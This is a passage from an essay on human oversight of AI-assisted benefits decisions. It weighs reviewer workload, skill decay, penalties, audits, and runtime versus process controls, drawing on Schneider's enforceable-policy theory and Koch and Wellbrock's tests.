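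Suppose the benefits office does this and finds that a proper check takes 12 minutes. Its reviewers have 150 hours a week, or 9,000 minutes, so they can properly check 750 of the 1,000 claims. Checking all of them would take 200 hours, which means hiring two more people. If the office can't afford that, it could keep spending 9 minutes on every claim, or it could spend 30 minutes on each of the 300 claims that seem most likely to contain an error.

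Assume that reviewers catch 60% of errors in 9 minutes and 90% in 30, that the riskiest 300 claims contain 35 of the 50 errors, and that reviewers overturn 2% of the correct recommendations they review.

| | 9 minutes on all 1,000 | 30 minutes on the riskiest 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | about 31 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 19 | about 5 |
| Wrong decisions issued | 39 | about 24 |

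The two plans catch almost the same number of errors. The second produces fewer wrong decisions mainly because reviewers have fewer chances to overturn a correct one.

The result depends on whether the office can tell which claims are risky. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in their pile, the pile must hold at least 34 of the 50 errors for them to catch 30. If it holds only 25, they catch about 22, and 28 get through. The office would then issue about 33 wrong decisions, still fewer than under the first plan, but it would cause more harm overall if a missed error is five times as harmful as a mistaken override. It can find out how many errors are in the other 700 claims only by having someone check a random sample of them.

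The other 700 also have a different legal status because no person takes part in those decisions. They are solely automated, so they need an exception under Article 22 or, in the UK, at least the Article 22C safeguards. Having reviewers glance at each one for a minute would not help, for the same reason that glancing at the "red" candidates didn't help the hiring manager.

Choosing the 300 claimants for review also creates duties. In 2024 the Dutch tax ministry asked for advice on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for inspection. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted that software may, under conditions, steer cases to a meaningful human review. In a letter of August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) wrote that being selected may have serious consequences for a person only after meaningful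 human intervention, and must not automatically have other serious consequences. For example, if the riskiest 300 claimants wait an extra month for their money, the selection may have harmed them before any reviewer opens the file. The organisation must also check periodically whether the selection discriminates.

The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reports that the regulator had three concerns about the authority's selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority could not yet demonstrate that it did. An office that moves its reviewers to the risky claims therefore still needs the minimum record for each of those claims.

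### Skills that fade while the results stay good

Reviewers can also lose the ability to check, as Bainbridge warned. Bauer observes that this ability "decays precisely when the system is good", and that nobody can see the decay in the output. Reviewers get less practice at finding mistakes as the AI improves.

An ordinary quality report can miss a decline in reviewers' skill. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors per 1,000 claims and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 20 get through. Two years later, the AI makes only 25 errors, but the reviewers are out of practice and catch 20%, so 20 still get through. The manager sees the same error rate and concludes that the review still works. Then a faulty update takes the AI back to 50 errors, and the office sends out 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims.

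Planting errors or regularly giving reviewers cases without the AI would reveal the decline, and the unaided cases would also give them practice. New staff are a harder problem because they may never have learned to do the job without the AI. The office could have them decide claims unaided for their first few months, but this is slower, and a manager with a backlog will be tempted to skip it.

The authority also notes that evaluating an algorithm can take different skills from making the decision. A caseworker may know benefits law very well but not know why the software keeps misreading one employer's payslips. In such cases, the authority suggests that caseworkers work in a team with colleagues who understand the system.

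### Penalties for failing to check

Lawyers are the best-known professionals to have got into trouble for not checking AI outputs. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation. Courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings. The fines and publicity may have prevented many more, but they haven't ended the problem.

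A penalty is easy to justify when a lawyer cites a case without checking it, because looking up a case takes a few minutes, the lawyer knows that it is her job, and her opponent has a strong reason to look it up too. People in other professions make the same mistake with less risk of anyone noticing. In *AI Output*, a blog post about accounting firms that published AI-invented material, the auditor Hom (2026) recommends an equally simple remedy, which is to ask for the sources and open them yourself.

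A benefits reviewer, by contrast, has 9 minutes for a check that takes 12. Claimants may not know when a refusal is wrong, so most missed errors never come to light. A penalty for missing an error would therefore punish her more or less at random, and for her manager's staffing decisions.

It would also change which recommendations she overturns. In the earlier calculation, she overruled the AI once she was more than 50% sure that it was wrong. If she now expects a penalty worth 3 on the same scale for each error she misses, the harm of a miss rises from 1 to 4, and her threshold falls to 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. She will then overturn some recommendations that she thinks are probably right. If the office instead penalizes mistaken overrides by the same amount, her threshold rises to 80%.

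Punishing both mistakes equally would leave the threshold at 50% if both were equally likely to come to light. But an override leaves an entry in the log, while a missed error usually leaves no record. If the office discovers every mistaken override and one missed error in ten, her threshold is about 75%, close to that of the Polish clerks, even though the policy treats both mistakes alike. It makes more sense to penalize only conduct she controls, such as recording a check that she didn't do.

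Bauer's model concerns penalties for companies rather than for individual reviewers. Suppose a client pays a firm to have people ready to take over when an AI fails. The client can't see whether these people are any good, so the firm promises to pay a sum $L$ if the job fails. The client collects only if it can establish the failure. Bauer writes the probability of this as $\theta_0(1-\xi\kappa)$, where $\theta_0$ is the basic chance of proving a failure, $\xi$ is how far the tool that checks the work depends on the same AI model as the tool that produced it, and $\kappa$ is the share of errors such tools have in common. For a job worth $v$, the promise makes the client whole on average only if

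$$L \geq \frac{v}{\theta_0(1-\xi\kappa)}$$

If the job is worth £100,000, $\theta_0$ is 0.6 and $\xi\kappa$ is 0.2, the client can prove 48% of failures, and the firm has to promise to pay about £208,000. A court may refuse to enforce that because it is about twice the actual loss. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts strike down such a sum only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer argues that keeping human oversight capable could be such an interest, but that courts will recognise it only if these promises already distinguish good firms from bad ones, which the promises can do only if courts enforce them. The market can therefore get stuck in a state where courts award no more than the actual loss and clients can't use the promises to tell which firms are good.

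The model is hypothetical. Bauer calibrated its parameters instead of estimating them and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Bauer also runs a compliance firm. The model doesn't address how a penalty would change reviewers' behaviour. Still, the inequality is useful to an office that outsources its human review. If the office can prove only half of the reviewers' failures, a contract that only refunds the fee gives the supplier little reason to keep good reviewers.

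### Checklists and tests of effectiveness

An auditor who inspects these measures can easily end up checking only paperwork. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) proposes ways to verify compliance with the Act and classifies each as a control, such as a documented procedure, or a test, which measures how something performs. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness and safety are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls. An auditor who used those seven controls would confirm that a person can take over from the system and that tamper-evident logs exist, but would not learn whether anyone notices a wrong output.

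Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by starting with a checklist and testing reviewers if the results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but an office with perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers would clearly pass the checklist, so its reviewers would not be tested. Testing some offices at random, whatever their checklist results, would be safer. Langer and colleagues also worry that an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible. An office can guard against this by writing down, before the test, what catch rate it would regard as a failure.

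Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem. In many companies, a manager reviews a monthly report and looks into anything unusual, and the auditor has to decide whether this review would catch a serious error in the accounts. In its 2013 alert, the PCAOB warned auditors that a sign-off proves little and told them to examine what the manager expected to see, how large a difference would prompt an investigation, and how the manager investigated and resolved the differences that came up. Auditors also have to consider whether the manager has the competence and authority for the job, and whether the report is reliable.

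If the change needed to trigger an investigation is set too high, the review can miss a persistent fault. Suppose the benefits manager expects 400 refusals a week and investigates if the number moves by more than 50. A fault in the AI that causes 40 extra wrongful refusals a week would not trigger an investigation on its own. The manager could do this review conscientiously every week for a year and miss about 2,000 wrongful refusals. An auditor can discover this from the threshold alone, before looking at any signatures. The auditor can then pick a week when the number did move by more than 50 and ask which claims the manager opened, what was wrong with them and what changed afterwards.

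The same approach works for the other measures.

| Measure | What a checklist accepts | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A policy that lets reviewers overrule the AI | Recent overrides, and what happened to the people who made them |
| Training | An attendance list | Catch rates and mistaken overrides before and after |
| Workload | A target of 9 minutes per claim | Timed checks of each type of claim, set against the hours available |
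| Monitoring | A signed weekly report | A problem the report revealed, and what the manager did about it |

The results go out of date. Langer and colleagues ask whether to repeat tests after every software update or change of staff, which could be very expensive. The benefits office could repeat a short test with planted errors after each major update and run the full audit once a year.

An outside auditor can overlook the same mistakes as the office it audits if both use the same AI model. Ghanem notes that standards for checking software define independence by who manages and pays the checker. An auditor can meet that definition and still use the same model as the office, so the office should ask which AI tools the auditor uses as well as who pays it.

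### When the reviewer takes the blame for the system

All these measures assume that the office should be using the AI. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make this too easy to assume. Governments adopt such rules with little evidence that people can provide the oversight required. The rules then make a flawed system seem safe, and let the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm it does. The Dutch authority cites a similar warning from Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, that reviewers can be blamed for harm caused by bad design or by the decision to use an algorithm at all.

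Green would shift the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm for this kind of decision and show empirically that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Before buying the software, the benefits office would have to test whether reviewers catch errors in 9 minutes, which at present it would find out only afterwards, if at all.

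This proposal has problems too. A trial before adoption can't show how reviewers will perform after two years of routinely agreeing with the system. The people who approve the system may be as hurried as the reviewers, and may sign a long report they haven't read. Human review can also reduce errors, as it did in the earlier example, where the careful reviewer cut the office's wrong decisions from 50 to 39. That is compatible with Green's argument, which is only that the agency should have to prove the benefit of review before relying on it.

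The Polish case supports him on one important point. The ministry kept the scoring formula secret, and in 2015 it quietly changed the target shares of the three profiles from 20, 60 and 20% to 15, 70 and 15%. By its own estimate, this affected the classification of hundreds of thousands of people. A brave and well-trained clerk could have corrected an individual's profile, but she could not have known about the quota, let alone changed it. The formula became public only after a campaign group won a court case. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because an act of parliament should have set the rules on what data it used, and the government withdrew it in 2019.

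## Deciding which duties to enforce at runtime and which through process

The benefits office can't afford every control, so for each duty its manager has to choose whether to pay for software that enforces it or for training, staff and audits. People who favour one kind of control are largely right when they criticise the other kind's weaknesses, but those weaknesses don't show that their own kind is enough.

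### The argument for process controls

The case for securing validation through process has four steps:

1. Validation is a mental act, because a reviewer has to compare the output with other evidence and be ready to reject it.
2. Runtime controls respond only to events, such as a click, an opened document or a sent letter.
3. Runtime controls therefore can't verify that anyone validated an output.
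4. Validation therefore belongs to governance, training and audit.

Validation is only partly a mental act. When a reviewer adds up the payslips, the software can require her to enter her total before she sees the AI's figure, but it can't capture her readiness to reject the refusal in the same way.

Better design can turn more of a duty into events that a computer can check. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) studied a version of HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, that breaks its 84 clauses on sharing patients' information into 881 logical conditions. Of these, 578 needed human judgement, for example on whether a hospital believes that a death was suspicious. The paper estimated that modest design work, such as standardising message formats, would let a computer check 402 of the 578. That would leave people to judge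 176 conditions, or 20% of the 881.

Some of that gain only moves the judgement to someone else. A program can check whether a message has the tag "medications", but the sender chooses the tag and may choose the wrong one. Garg and colleagues had not yet built the system, and they counted conditions without knowing how often each one comes up in a hospital. Still, their estimate shows that how much software can check depends partly on how people set up the work.

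Runtime controls can verify that a reviewer is validating recommendations over many claims, but not on a single claim. They respond only to events, and a reviewer who checked the payslips can leave the same log as one who only opened them. Over many claims, if a reviewer catches 29 planted errors in a row and rarely overturns correct recommendations, she is almost certainly checking, and all of this evidence comes from events in the running system.

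The bigger problem with arguing from the limits of runtime controls to the need for process controls is that auditors can't observe mental acts either. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) describes a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that runs a special test on X-rays. He is allowed to send a patient's record there for treatment, but not just to make money. In the paper's model, the X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. If he sends a record even though the X-ray was clear, an auditor can prove a breach, because nobody whose only aim was treatment would take the extra step. If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record was both right for the patient and profitable for the physician, so the log would be the same whichever reason he had.

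An auditor can therefore sometimes prove that someone broke a rule about purposes, but Tschantz and colleagues consider proving compliance "practically impossible". They don't think this matters much, because the physician is still doing the right thing, even if for the wrong reason. This is less reassuring in the benefits office, because a reviewer who approves a correct refusal without reading it will approve a wrong one just as readily.

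Hospital double-checks show how people can follow a process control without doing the work it was meant to secure. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. According to Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but only about 1% of them got one. The study's abstract, reproduced in IVTEAM's *double checking and medication administration errors full text*, reports that nurses nearly always did some kind of double-check, but the first nurse had usually shared information that could influence the second. Such checks did no better than a single nurse at reducing errors or their severity, and double-checks averaged 6.4 minutes each. The study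 was observational, so nurses may have double-checked difficult doses more often, which would hide some of the benefit.

A signature from the second nurse would have satisfied an auditor who looked only at the paperwork. The argument for process controls therefore shows only that a gate can't secure validation by itself, not that training, policy and audit can.

### The argument for runtime controls

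Supporters of runtime controls argue that policies produce paperwork, that audits come after the harm, and that only a control an action must pass through binds anyone. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI in companies, requires companies to turn written policies into rules that software can enforce. Each time the software applies a rule, it should record at least the policy and its version, the facts it evaluated, the result, the time and any exception. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) goes further and defines human governance to mean that a system cannot complete any high-risk action without human control. It also requires more than one person to approve high-impact actions.

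The complaint that process controls produce only paperwork is often fair. Janssen points out that an auditor can certify a company's management system under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, even though the standard does not define what a record must contain to prove a particular legal finding. But the complaint is about untested policies, and an office that measures its reviewers' catch rates also has evidence of how well they detect errors.

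Timing is a better reason to prefer runtime controls. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37 of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, but only 6 made clear where anyone could stop the agent, and 1 how an affected person could challenge the result. Developers may have controls they don't describe in public, so these figures don't show how many systems lack them.

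An audit comes too late if the office can no longer repair the harm. The office can pay a wrongly refused claimant her arrears, but it can't undo an eviction. If it relied only on a monthly audit, the AI fault that causes 40 extra wrongful refusals a week would lead to about 160 wrongful refusal letters before anyone found it. A gate with reviewers who catch 60% of errors would reduce that to 64. But without the audit, the office might never learn about those 64, and the fault would continue to affect people who apply in later months.

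A control in the path of an action binds people only to the event it checks, so it is also misleading to call it the only kind of control that binds them. Many hospitals have nurses scan barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, a study protocol, cites research by Koppel and colleagues, who found 15 kinds of workaround with 31 causes. In one of them, staff attached patients' barcodes to the computer carts, so a nurse could scan the right code without going near the patient and the software would record a match.

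Staff may do this because of practical obstacles rather than laziness. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of hospital studies, lists missing or unusable barcodes, interruptions, poor network connections and software that doesn't fit the clinical routine. A stricter scanner would fix few of these problems, because someone still has to replace the wristbands that don't scan and redesign the medicine round.

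A control can be useful without being in the path of every action. Baum and Laux argue that a person who monitors a system and is well prepared to intervene may protect people better than one who must approve every decision but only rubber-stamps them. So the argument for runtime controls shows that policies and audits are insufficient, but not that a gate is sufficient. The argument for process controls has the same flaw.

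### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have a more exact account of what software can enforce by watching a system and stopping it. Fred Schneider, who later wrote *Hyperproperties* with Clarkson, set it out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). His monitor observes each step a program is about to take and ends the run if that step would break a rule. Its decision can depend on what has happened so far in the run, but not on future steps or on other ways the run could have gone.

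A rule that such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions. First, it must be possible to judge each run separately. If $\Pi$ is the set of runs a system can produce and $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ means that run $\sigma$ is acceptable, the system obeys the rule exactly when

$$\forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat{P}(\sigma)$$

The other two conditions concern the moment of the breach:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall \sigma:\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

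Here $\tau$ is an unfinished run, $\tau\sigma$ is the same run after it continues, and $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of a run. The left formula means that a breach cannot be repaired later, and the right one means that every breach shows after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they forbid some definite bad event.

A runtime monitor can detect a breach of the rule "No refusal letter may go out before a reviewer approves it", because the breach happens when the unapproved letter goes out, and a later approval doesn't undo it. The monitor can never detect a breach of "Every claimant must eventually get a decision", because any unfinished claim could still end in a decision. It also can't enforce a ban on relying on the AI, because a single run can't show whether a reviewer relied on it.

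The office can sometimes enforce a stricter rule in place of the one it wants. For instance, it can hide the recommendation from reviewers so that they cannot rely on it. Schneider warns that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless conduct, and here reviewers would lose useful warnings.

A duty must meet Schneider's conditions to be enforceable at runtime, but the monitor must also be able to prevent the forbidden step. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login. But it can't enforce a rule that someone must answer a request within three minutes, because it can't stop time. Similarly, the benefits software can block an approval in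 the first two minutes after a reviewer opens a claim, but it can't make her decide within 30 days. It can alert the manager on day 25, who can then reassign the claim.

The monitor also has to cover every way the forbidden event can happen, and Schneider notes that some of these may be hidden deep inside a program. For example, a gate on the letter-writing software wouldn't stop an employee from phoning the claimant with the refusal.

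This result covers only rules about steps the monitor can observe. No software records whether someone weighs up the payslips, so the result doesn't explain why software can't enforce careful thought. It also doesn't rule out checks by a manager who plants errors or hides recommendations at random, because she compares many claims and knows things the monitor doesn't, such as which recommendations are wrong. An approval gate is slightly more powerful than Schneider's monitor because it can hold a step and release it later. Researchers have since shown that monitors that can hold back or insert steps can enforce some further rules, but those monitors still work from a single run.

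### Two tests for placing a duty

Schneider's conditions rule out runtime enforcement for some duties but don't establish whether an office should use it for the others. Koch (2026) proposes a rubric with six criteria in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*.

| Criterion | Suits a runtime control | Suits another control |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Someone must prevent the harm before the action | People can mostly judge the harm afterwards |
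| Observability | Software has the facts it needs before the action | Important facts are missing or emerge later |
| Clarity of the rule | A precise rule is possible | The rule needs interpretation or balancing |
| Need for judgement | Little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Clarity of evidence | A log can show what the control did and who was responsible | The evidence is ambiguous |

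Before scoring a duty, Koch rewrites it in a fixed form:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

The seven parts are who acts ($a$), the action ($x$), what it affects ($r$), the condition ($\phi$), the control's decision ($\delta$), the evidence ($\epsilon$) and the person accountable for the control ($o$). For example, the benefits software ($a$) sends a refusal letter ($x$) that affects a claimant's income ($r$). The control holds or releases the letter ($\delta$) depending on whether an authorised reviewer has approved the current version of the claim ($\phi$). The evidence is the approval entry ($\epsilon$), and the head of claims is accountable ($o$). The exercise is useful even when it fails, as when the manager tries it on "weigh all relevant facts" and can't write a condition $\phi$ that software could evaluate.

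The rubric has no weights, so it doesn't settle what to do when the criteria disagree. A wrongful refusal can be very hard to undo, which favours a runtime control, while the question of whether it is wrongful needs judgement, which favours a person. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reduce the choice to four yes-or-no questions:

- **Observable ($O$):** can the system observe the event before or as it happens?
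- **Decidable ($D$):** is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- **Timely ($T$):** can the control intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- **Attestable ($A$):** if enforcement is imperfect, can someone still reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

For a requirement $r$, their logic is

$$\text{runtime candidate}(r) \Leftarrow O(r) \land D(r) \land T(r)$$

$$\text{assurance-first}(r) \Leftarrow A(r) \land \neg\big(O(r) \land D(r) \land T(r)\big)$$

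A duty is a candidate for runtime control if it passes the tests of observability, decidability and timeliness. If it fails any of them but the evidence survives, it belongs mainly to audit, which Koch and Wellbrock call assurance. They leave a duty to human judgement when people disagree about what it means. If an event can be neither observed at the time nor reconstructed later, an organisation has to deal with it in advance, through system design, procedures or the choice of supplier.

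Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways. The two formulas classify nine of these and leave seven to the surrounding explanation. The formulas can also conflict with the explanation. For example, they assign a vague duty with good records to audit, while the explanation assigns it to human judgement. This conflict does little harm in practice, because an auditor can use judgement.

A bigger weakness is that the four questions test whether software can enforce a rule, not whether the rule achieves its purpose. "The reviewer must open the file" passes all four, even though she could open the file without reading it. Koch addresses this elsewhere by asking whether a control keeps the meaning of the original objective or has narrowed it into "a misleading heuristic". The office should ask that about every duty that passes.

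Nobody has validated either test in the field. Koch describes his work as a "position-plus-method paper". Koch and Wellbrock based theirs on 24 sources and an invented example about an AI agent that buys supplies, and they call for future research on whether different people reach the same answers. Koch worked on both tests, so their similarity is not independent support. Both concern the actions of AI agents, so applying them to human reviewers goes beyond their original scope. The benefits office can at least have two managers answer the four questions separately and discuss any duty they place differently.

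### Six duties in the benefits office

The table applies the four questions to six duties that a law or policy might impose on the office.

| Duty | Answers | Main control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve a refusal | Yes to all four, since software can count approvals while it holds the letter | Runtime: a gate that requires two authorised accounts and hides each answer from the other reviewer | Both approvals, with the time, each person's authority and the version of the claim |
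| A document cited in the decision must exist | Yes to all four, since the document is either in the file or not | Runtime: software looks up each citation and holds the letter if a document is missing | The result of each lookup, with the document's number and version |
| The reviewer must open the file | Yes to all four, if the file is electronic and the office lists the documents | Runtime: the "approve" button stays grey until she opens them | A log of opened documents, by type |
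| The reviewer must weigh all relevant facts | Not observable or decidable, since weighing is mental and nobody can list every relevant fact in advance; partly attestable | Process: enough time, training and blind second review | Written findings, planted omissions that she caught, and disagreements with the second reviewer |
| The score may not be the sole basis | Not observable or timely, since one claim doesn't show what she would have done with other payslips; attestable over many claims | Process: an audit with invented claims in which the score favours refusal and the payslips favour a grant | How often the payslips change her decision |
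| Reviewers must be competent | Not observable when she decides, and only partly decidable; attestable through tests | Process: training and a test before she starts, repeated after major updates | Catch rates and mistaken overrides, with the date of the test |

A refusal could pass all three runtime controls in under a minute if two reviewers opened the payslips without reading them and clicked "approve", and every document cited in the letter existed. The controls are still worth having because they are easy to run and rule out some clear failures. For example, a lookup would have caught the invented court decisions that lawyers have cited. But it wouldn't catch a real decision cited for something it doesn't say, or a real payslip quoted with the wrong amount.

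The gate for two approvals is also weaker than it seems, because the software can hide each reviewer's answer from the other but can't stop them from talking. The nurses' experience suggests that they will. The manager can check for this by planting the same errors in both reviewers' work. If each reviewer misses 40% of the errors and both miss the same 35%, well above the 16% expected if their misses were unrelated, either they are sharing answers or some errors are much harder to spot than others. The manager can then have them review a similar set in separate rooms and see whether the overlap shrinks.

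The office could enforce the sole-basis duty at runtime under the weaker reading, which only requires the file to contain some evidence besides the score. Software can check for a payslip instantly, so the answers to all four questions become yes, but only because the duty now requires very little. The office should therefore settle what a duty means, with legal advice if necessary, before deciding where to enforce it. Even under the stronger reading, the audit only shows how a reviewer usually decides and can't show whether the payslips mattered in one claimant's case.

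The duty to ensure that reviewers are competent is easier to divide between process and runtime. People have to decide what a reviewer must know and test whether she knows it. Once the manager has entered the results, software can refuse approvals from anyone without a recent pass. A pass is still weak evidence that a reviewer would notice if the AI got worse, since few physicians in the heart-sound trial noticed when the AI's performance declined.

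### How the two kinds of control depend on each other

A gate can require a second approval, but the office still needs enough staff to do the second review. If the office refuses 400 claims a week and each second review takes 9 minutes, the reviews add 60 hours of work a week, which means hiring two more people. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists the lack of a second nurse, heavy workloads and frequent interruptions among the main barriers to double-checking. If a manager installs the gate without hiring anyone, staff may record more approvals but do less checking.

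Process controls depend on the software as much as runtime controls do. An auditor can't calculate a catch rate unless the system kept the recommendation as the reviewer first saw it, and nobody can safely plant an error in a live claim unless the software stops the resulting letter from being sent. Nian and colleagues describe runtime enforcement as one of the main ways to enable later audits, because the mechanism that intercepts an action can also record which policy applied and what happened. They add that such records often identify whoever carried out an action more reliably than the people who delegated it. For example, if a manager tells a reviewer to clear the backlog by Friday, the approval log will contain the reviewer's name but not the manager's instruction.

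Somebody therefore also has to examine the manager's decisions. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as layers that include staff, managers, organisations and regulators, and argue that human oversight may itself need further layers of oversight to be effective. In the benefits office, the gate checks that a reviewer approved the refusal, the manager tests whether the reviewer catches errors, and an outside auditor can check whether the manager gave the reviewer enough time.

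The office should also adjust the division between runtime and process controls as it learns. Garg and colleagues' method works in rounds. The computer checks every condition that the log can settle, then returns to the rest of the policy when more information arrives. Some conditions always remain for a human auditor. The office could handle errors similarly. Suppose a blind second review of 400 claims finds six in which the AI counted the same payslip twice. The office can add a check for duplicate payslips, so reviewers no longer have to look for them, and use the next review to look for other errors. It should keep a few duplicates among its planted errors to test the new check.

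### When a duty is in the wrong place

If the office leaves a precise and urgent rule to policy and audit, it will find breaches only after they have done harm. Suppose the staff handbook requires two approvals for every refusal, but the software sends the letter after one. If reviewers forget the second approval 2% of the time, and that amounts to 8 refusals a week, an annual audit would find about 400 letters that should not have gone out. A runtime check could have held all of them.

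The opposite mistake is to turn a matter of judgement into a runtime rule. The manager could add a box that reads "I have considered all relevant facts" and disable the "approve" button until the reviewer ticks it. The office would collect 1,000 ticks a week without learning whether reviewers had considered the facts. It might even be worse off, because a manager with a complete set of ticks may see no reason to pay for a blind second review. Koch and Wellbrock call duties like this "misplaced" rather than failed runtime rules, because better software wouldn't help.

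A rule that suits runtime enforcement can still fail if someone attaches it to the wrong event. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, a purchasing agent uses an outdated supplier record and sends an order to a company that is no longer on the approved list, because nothing checked the list when the order went out. In another, the agent correctly waits for a person's approval, but the record doesn't show who gave it or what information they had, so even if the purchase was fine, nobody can prove it.

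Rules that are too rigid cause a different kind of harm. Koch and Wellbrock describe a policy that blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase. If the benefits software refused to process any claim without payslips, it would shut out people whose employers have closed or paid them in cash. If that applied to 3% of claimants, 30 more people would be stuck each week, or 120 after a month. Reviewers trying to help them might upload a blank page and label it "payslip", much as hospital staff attached barcodes to carts. The office can avoid this by letting a named senior colleague accept other evidence of income and record why. The software can enforce that exception, but someone has to judge whether a handwritten letter from a former employer is good enough.
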